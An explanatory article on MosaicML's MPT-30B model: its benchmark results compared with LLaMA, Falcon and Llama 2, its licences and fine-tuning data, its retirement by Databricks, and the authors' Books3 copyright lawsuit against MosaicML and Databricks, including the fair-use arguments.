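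Chat solved 61 of the 164 problems (37.2%), an impressive result for a general conversational model. MosaicML wrote that Chat outperformed every model in its comparison except WizardCoder. It also wrote that "MPT-30B models" beat LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B by a wide margin and outperformed purpose-built models such as StarCoder. That is true of Chat, but the base model scored well below StarCoder and beat LLaMA-30B by only 3.3 points, or about five problems. That lead is not very secure, because the test set-ups differed. WizardCoder 15B's score rose by 2.5 points, from 57.3% to 59.8%, when Luo and colleagues switched from averaging many attempts to taking one fixed answer per problem. Meta may also have taken the 25.0% from MosaicML's published results, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

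Results were similar on MBPP, a second set of Python problems, where MPT-30B solved 32.8%, LLaMA-30B 30.2% and Falcon-40B 29.8%. The base model was probably a little better than LLaMA-30B at programming, even though it was far behind on MMLU.

Falcon-40B's near-zero score on HumanEval is suspicious. MosaicML reported the same problem in an appendix to the launch post. Most of its scores for other models agreed with outside results, but Falcon-40B-Instruct did much worse in its tests than in the WizardCoder paper. MosaicML had used the same prompts for every model and asked readers for a better way to prompt Falcon. On MBPP, where Meta gave each model three worked examples, Falcon-40B was nearly as good as LLaMA-30B, so it could evidently write simple Python. Meta gave no examples on HumanEval, and without them Falcon-40B probably failed to produce code in the form the test required.

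MosaicML's HumanEval comparison exaggerates Falcon's weakness, but its broader explanation, that MPT-30B was better at programming because it was trained on plenty of code, is plausible. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged that they had been conservative with code in the Falcon models. Code made up only 3% of the training data for Falcon-180B, their largest model, and they wrote that they could have raised the share to between 10% and 30%, a range that includes MPT-30B's share.

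### Overtaken by Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than four weeks after MPT-30B, and allowed commercial use. The 13-billion-parameter version beat MPT-30B in every category of Meta's comparison except code, scoring 54.8 on MMLU and 28.7 in mathematics against MPT-30B's 46.9 and 9.1. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.56 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 17% less than MosaicML used for MPT-30B. With fewer than half the parameters, it was also cheaper to run. Its weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so they fit on a 40-gigabyte A100 without the rounding to lower precision that MPT-30B needed.

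Companies that could afford to run a larger model had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 68.9 on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5, and beat MPT-30B on code. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, the closest in size to MPT-30B, but held it back because there hadn't been time for enough safety testing. MPT-30B still had a context window twice as long as Llama 2's and scored slightly higher on code than the 13-billion-parameter version. For most other purposes, a company choosing an open model at the end of July 2023 had little reason to pick MPT-30B.

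The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. It gives MPT-30B a score of 86, the same as LLaMA-13B. Falcon-40B has 91, the smallest Llama 2 has 84 and MPT-7B has 74. MPT-30B ranked 7th of the 13 models that Epoch tracked at the time of its release. By 4 December 2026 it was 232nd of 248, and the top score was 173.

The tie with LLaMA-13B matches Meta's table, but Epoch's figures probably aren't independent of Meta's. Most of the benchmark results Epoch lists for MPT-30B equal Meta's when rounded to the nearest point. One clear exception is GSM8K, where Epoch lists 34%, about twice what either Meta or the Open LLM Leaderboard reported.

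Databricks kept MPT-30B available for some time after better models had appeared. According to its *AI models maintenance policy*, it stopped offering the base model and Instruct by the token on 30 August 2024. Customers could still reserve computing capacity to run them until 19 December 2025, when Databricks ended that service for both models and for DBRX, its own later model. It recommended models from Meta's Llama family as replacements. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could carry on using them.

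MPT-30B is also used as a hardware benchmark, for which the quality of its answers doesn't matter. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in data-centre chips, provides a ready-made benchmark that trains the model on AMD's MI300X chips with MosaicML's LLM Foundry code. *Training MPT-30B with LLM Foundry on ROCm* (2026), which contains AMD's instructions, is dated 6 February, seven weeks after Databricks stopped hosting the model (ROCm is AMD's software for running such programs). The benchmark records how many training examples the chips process per second and whether the model's prediction error falls as it should. An old model works as well as a new one for this purpose, and MPT-30B has the advantage of a public design and public training code.

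## Instruct and Chat, the licences, and the dispute over books

MosaicML released the three versions of MPT-30B under three different licences. It chose a permissive one for the base model, but the text it used for fine-tuning limited its options for the other two.

| Version | Licence at launch | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B (base) | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use; developers could sell modified versions on their own terms |
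| Instruct | CC-BY-SA-3.0 | Commercial use; anyone distributing a modified version had to give credit and use the same licence |
| Chat | CC-BY-NC-SA-4.0 | Non-commercial use only, with the same condition on modified versions |

For Instruct, MosaicML started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees and available for commercial use. According to the launch post from Databricks, MosaicML wanted more examples, so it doubled the set by adding part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a collection of conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies from an AI assistant. The combined set and the finished model both had the same licence as Dolly.

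MosaicML then added eight public datasets to make use of the 8,192-token window. Several pair a long text with a task, such as answering questions about research papers (QASPER) or summarising television transcripts (SummScreen). Others cover school maths and database queries.

Instruct's licence seems to have changed since. *MPT*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, listed the model under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. If that is right, developers no longer have to share modified versions on the same terms, but it is unclear when or why the licence changed.

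Chat's fine-tuning set was far larger, at 1.54 billion tokens, and MosaicML went through it six times. The model card, MosaicML's *MPT-30B-Chat* (2023), lists eight sources. ShareGPT supplied 53% of the tokens, Camel 20%, WizardLM 19% and five smaller sets the remaining 8%. Chat learned to converse largely by imitating ChatGPT. ShareGPT consists of conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, Camel and WizardLM consist of text generated with OpenAI's models, and MosaicML described one of the small sets as output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

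This saved MosaicML the cost of paying people to write conversations, but OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. That probably explains the non-commercial licence, though MosaicML didn't say so. It called Chat a research artifact and said it had released the model to show what MPT-30B could do with a large, high-quality fine-tuning set. The licence may not have satisfied OpenAI, since a free model can compete too. It also kept businesses from using Chat commercially, though Chat had MosaicML's best programming score. They could instead fine-tune the base model on their own data, a service MosaicML sold.

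### Safety work

MosaicML published very little about safety. The launch post reports only capability tests. In the base model's card, the company advised developers not to let people interact with the model without further guardrails and the users' consent. The Chat card warns that the model can get facts wrong and could generate "lewd, biased or otherwise offensive outputs". MosaicML adapted this wording from EleutherAI's description of the older GPT-NeoX-20B. The card also mentions "great efforts" to clean the pretraining data, but gives no figures on how often the model produced offensive text.

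Two of MosaicML's choices may have made the fine-tuned versions somewhat safer. Instruct's training data from Anthropic includes replies that people preferred because they were less harmful, so the model may have learned to refuse some requests. Chat uses a format called ChatML, which separates a developer's instructions from a user's text. MosaicML wrote that this helps prevent prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. MosaicML reported no tests of either effect.

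### How open the release was

The European Open Source AI Index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, judges AI releases on more than whether the weights are available. It found MPT's weights and training code online, called the code well documented and the architecture "reasonably well-documented", and described the model card as "somewhat lacking in detail". It found no datasheet, a standard document describing how a dataset was made, but noted that the launch post included some of the same information.

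The Index was more critical of the base model's training data. It said that the data included C4, but that "a precise specification of source data is hard to find". This seems a little harsh, because MosaicML published a table naming all ten sources and their shares of the training mix. But the table doesn't identify individual documents, so an author checking for a particular book would have to look inside the source datasets.

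### Where the books came from

The Apache licence gives users MosaicML's permission to use the model, but it can't give them permission from anyone whose work MosaicML copied to train it. Its standard text also disclaims any warranty that the licensed material is free of infringement. A company could follow the licence and still be using a model whose training had infringed copyright.

The concern with MPT-30B is its use of RedPajama-Books, which included Books3. RedPajama-Books was the books section of the RedPajama dataset, which Together AI released in April 2023. RedPajama-Books supplied only 3% of MPT-30B's original training mix, but that is as much text as 440,000 copies of *The Great Gatsby*.

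Saveri Law Firm, which represents the authors now suing, traces Books3 in *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* to Bibliotik, a "shadow library" that distributed copyrighted books without permission. The *Order on Class Certification* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a separate case against Anthropic, puts the collection at 196,640 unauthorised copies. Hugging Face hosted Books3 until October 2023, four months after MPT-30B's release, when a notice citing "reported copyright infringement" replaced it.

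### The lawsuit

On 8 March 2024, Stewart O'Nan, Abdi Nazemian and Brian Keene sued MosaicML and Databricks in the same California court. Two more authors, Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds, filed a nearly identical suit in May, and the court combined the two as *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. The five hope to represent other authors whose registered books were in the data. They accused MosaicML of direct infringement for copying the books. Their original claim against Databricks alleged vicarious infringement, arguing that the parent company could control MosaicML and profited from what it did. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction or other disposal of the infringing material.

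The authors could be specific about MPT-30B because MosaicML's data table listed RedPajama-Books separately. They had much less information about DBRX, which Databricks released on 27 March 2024, 19 days after the first suit. Databricks said it had trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens but didn't specify the sources. In the two sides' joint letter, *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025), the authors cited a TechCrunch interview in which Naveen Rao, by then a Databricks vice president, was asked about copyrighted training data. He did not answer directly, and said only that the company had used open datasets known to the community.

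Databricks replied in the same letter that it had not used Books3 or RedPajama-Books to train DBRX. It also said it had already produced more than 40 terabytes of data in response to requests about the MPT models, and objected to doing the same for DBRX, which the authors had not mentioned in their complaints. A magistrate judge nevertheless ruled that DBRX was relevant.

In June 2025, Judge Charles Breyer, who is hearing the case, issued an *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025) that let the authors add a direct infringement claim over DBRX. In August, he dismissed that claim as "far too generalized", according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025). The claims over the MPT models remained.

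The authors tried again in January 2026, using evidence that Databricks had to disclose after their earlier attempt. Their new complaint focused on copying during the development of DBRX, and also accused the companies of helping and encouraging others to infringe. Databricks objected that copying books in early development did not make DBRX itself an infringing product. In April, the court's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) let the claim go ahead. Breyer wrote that Databricks might still win on this point, but that the court needed evidence to decide how closely the copying was connected to DBRX. He also noted that the authors do not allege that books were in DBRX's final training data. Databricks' earlier statement about DBRX could therefore be true even if the company copied books during development.

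MosaicML's openness thus made it easier to bring a claim over its models than over DBRX, for which Databricks had not published such data. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Databricks of "newfound secrecy", but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused it.

Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May, settled most of the factual questions about MPT-30B. The companies admitted that:

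- MosaicML downloaded both RedPajama-Books and Books3, and stored copies with cloud providers.
- It used RedPajama-Books to train MPT-30B, MPT-7B and StoryWriter, the fiction version of MPT-7B.
- It fine-tuned StoryWriter on fiction that it had selected from Books3.
- It neither asked the five authors for permission nor paid them.

They denied infringement, argued that all of this was fair use, and denied distributing the datasets to customers. They raised more than a dozen other defences, including that some of the copyrights might be invalid. Redactions in the public version hide several admissions about Databricks' conduct. The companies still had not publicly identified the specific data used to train DBRX.

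### The arguments over fair use

Fair use is an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The party relying on the exception has to prove that it applies. In this case the parties mainly disagree about purpose, market effect, and whether it matters that the books came from a pirate library.

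Two other judges of the same court ruled on similar questions in June 2025. According to Husch Blackwell's *Recent Decisions Clarify Fair Use Doctrine in AI Context*, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use because it was "quintessentially transformative". In copyright law, a transformative use has a new purpose or character. But Alsup let a claim over Anthropic's pirated copies go to trial. According to the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3, the collection at issue in the MosaicML case, in early 2021. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

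In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on books from shadow libraries was fair use, but only on the evidence the authors in that case had presented. He wrote that AI companies "will generally need to pay copyright holders" to avoid liability. The authors have since asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Neither decision binds Breyer.

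The authors suing MosaicML have asked for judgment on how the company acquired the books and whether it distributed them. They argue that a transformative purpose can't excuse training on copies that a company didn't license or otherwise lawfully acquire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes this argument in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed with a technology-industry coalition. The EFF points out that Alsup expressed doubts about pirated copies without deciding the case on that basis, and that the Supreme Court has questioned whether a copier's good faith matters to fair use. It borrows an example from a copyright treatise: a reporter who gets a politician's private papers by lying should still be able to publish what they reveal.

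EFF also warns that the authors' rule would endanger open datasets such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Researchers often cannot trace the owners of all that material, let alone negotiate with them, and EFF expects that only the largest companies could afford the licences. This is a serious objection to a rule covering every unlicensed copy, but a weaker one to a narrower rule about pirate libraries. Web pages made up most of MPT-30B's original data, and a court could treat pages that their owners had put online differently from pirated books. EFF is right that MosaicML had no part in compiling the datasets. But the company separately downloaded Books3 and picked out its fiction for StoryWriter, so it deliberately sought out books for at least that model.

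Databricks argues that a language model needs a large and varied body of text to learn the structure of language, and that its models do not reproduce the authors' books. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade groups reply that the structure of language includes an author's choice and order of words, which copyright protects. They cite studies in which researchers extracted long passages of books from other language models, and argue that Databricks' expert used an unrealistic test.

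MPT-30B is probably less likely than many models to repeat a whole book, because MosaicML trained it on only slightly more than one pass through RedPajama-Books, and models tend to memorise text that is repeated in training. It could still copy famous passages, which also appear on many web pages. The publishers' point about purpose is stronger for StoryWriter, which MosaicML designed to read and write fiction, than for a general model like MPT-30B.

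The publishers' broader argument about market effect is that AI can flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copies a particular original. EFF answers that copyright protects authors against copying, not competition. It gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. If someone used a model trained on them to write other romances, Quinn might lose sales but would have no claim against books that did not copy protected parts of hers. The 2025 rulings also differ on this point. Chhabria took the threat of flooding seriously, while Alsup rejected the argument.

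The publishers cite research showing that monthly e-book publication has tripled since ChatGPT's release, and an August 2026 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that found that revenue per book fell most in the genres with the most AI text. OpenAI has asked a court in another case to strike the second study, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright suits. Neither finding measures the effect of MPT models. The publishers' argument may still succeed, because courts also consider what would happen if copying of the same kind became widespread.

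The publishers also say that MosaicML's copying harmed a growing market for licensing text to AI companies. They value the market at $7.47 billion, but that estimate also covers images, video and audio, according to the title of the report they cite. The earliest individual deal they date is from May 2024, about a year after MosaicML trained MPT-30B, so it is unclear what licences the company could have bought at the time. The law also protects potential markets, and the publishers argue that excusing unlicensed copying would stop this one from developing.

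Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. Breyer could accept the fair use defence for training and still rule against MosaicML over how it got the books. The court moved the hearing from 30 October 2026 to 18 December and will hold it by video, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Breyer will also consider requests to exclude two witnesses' testimony and nine requests from outside groups to file briefs. The court has not set a trial date.
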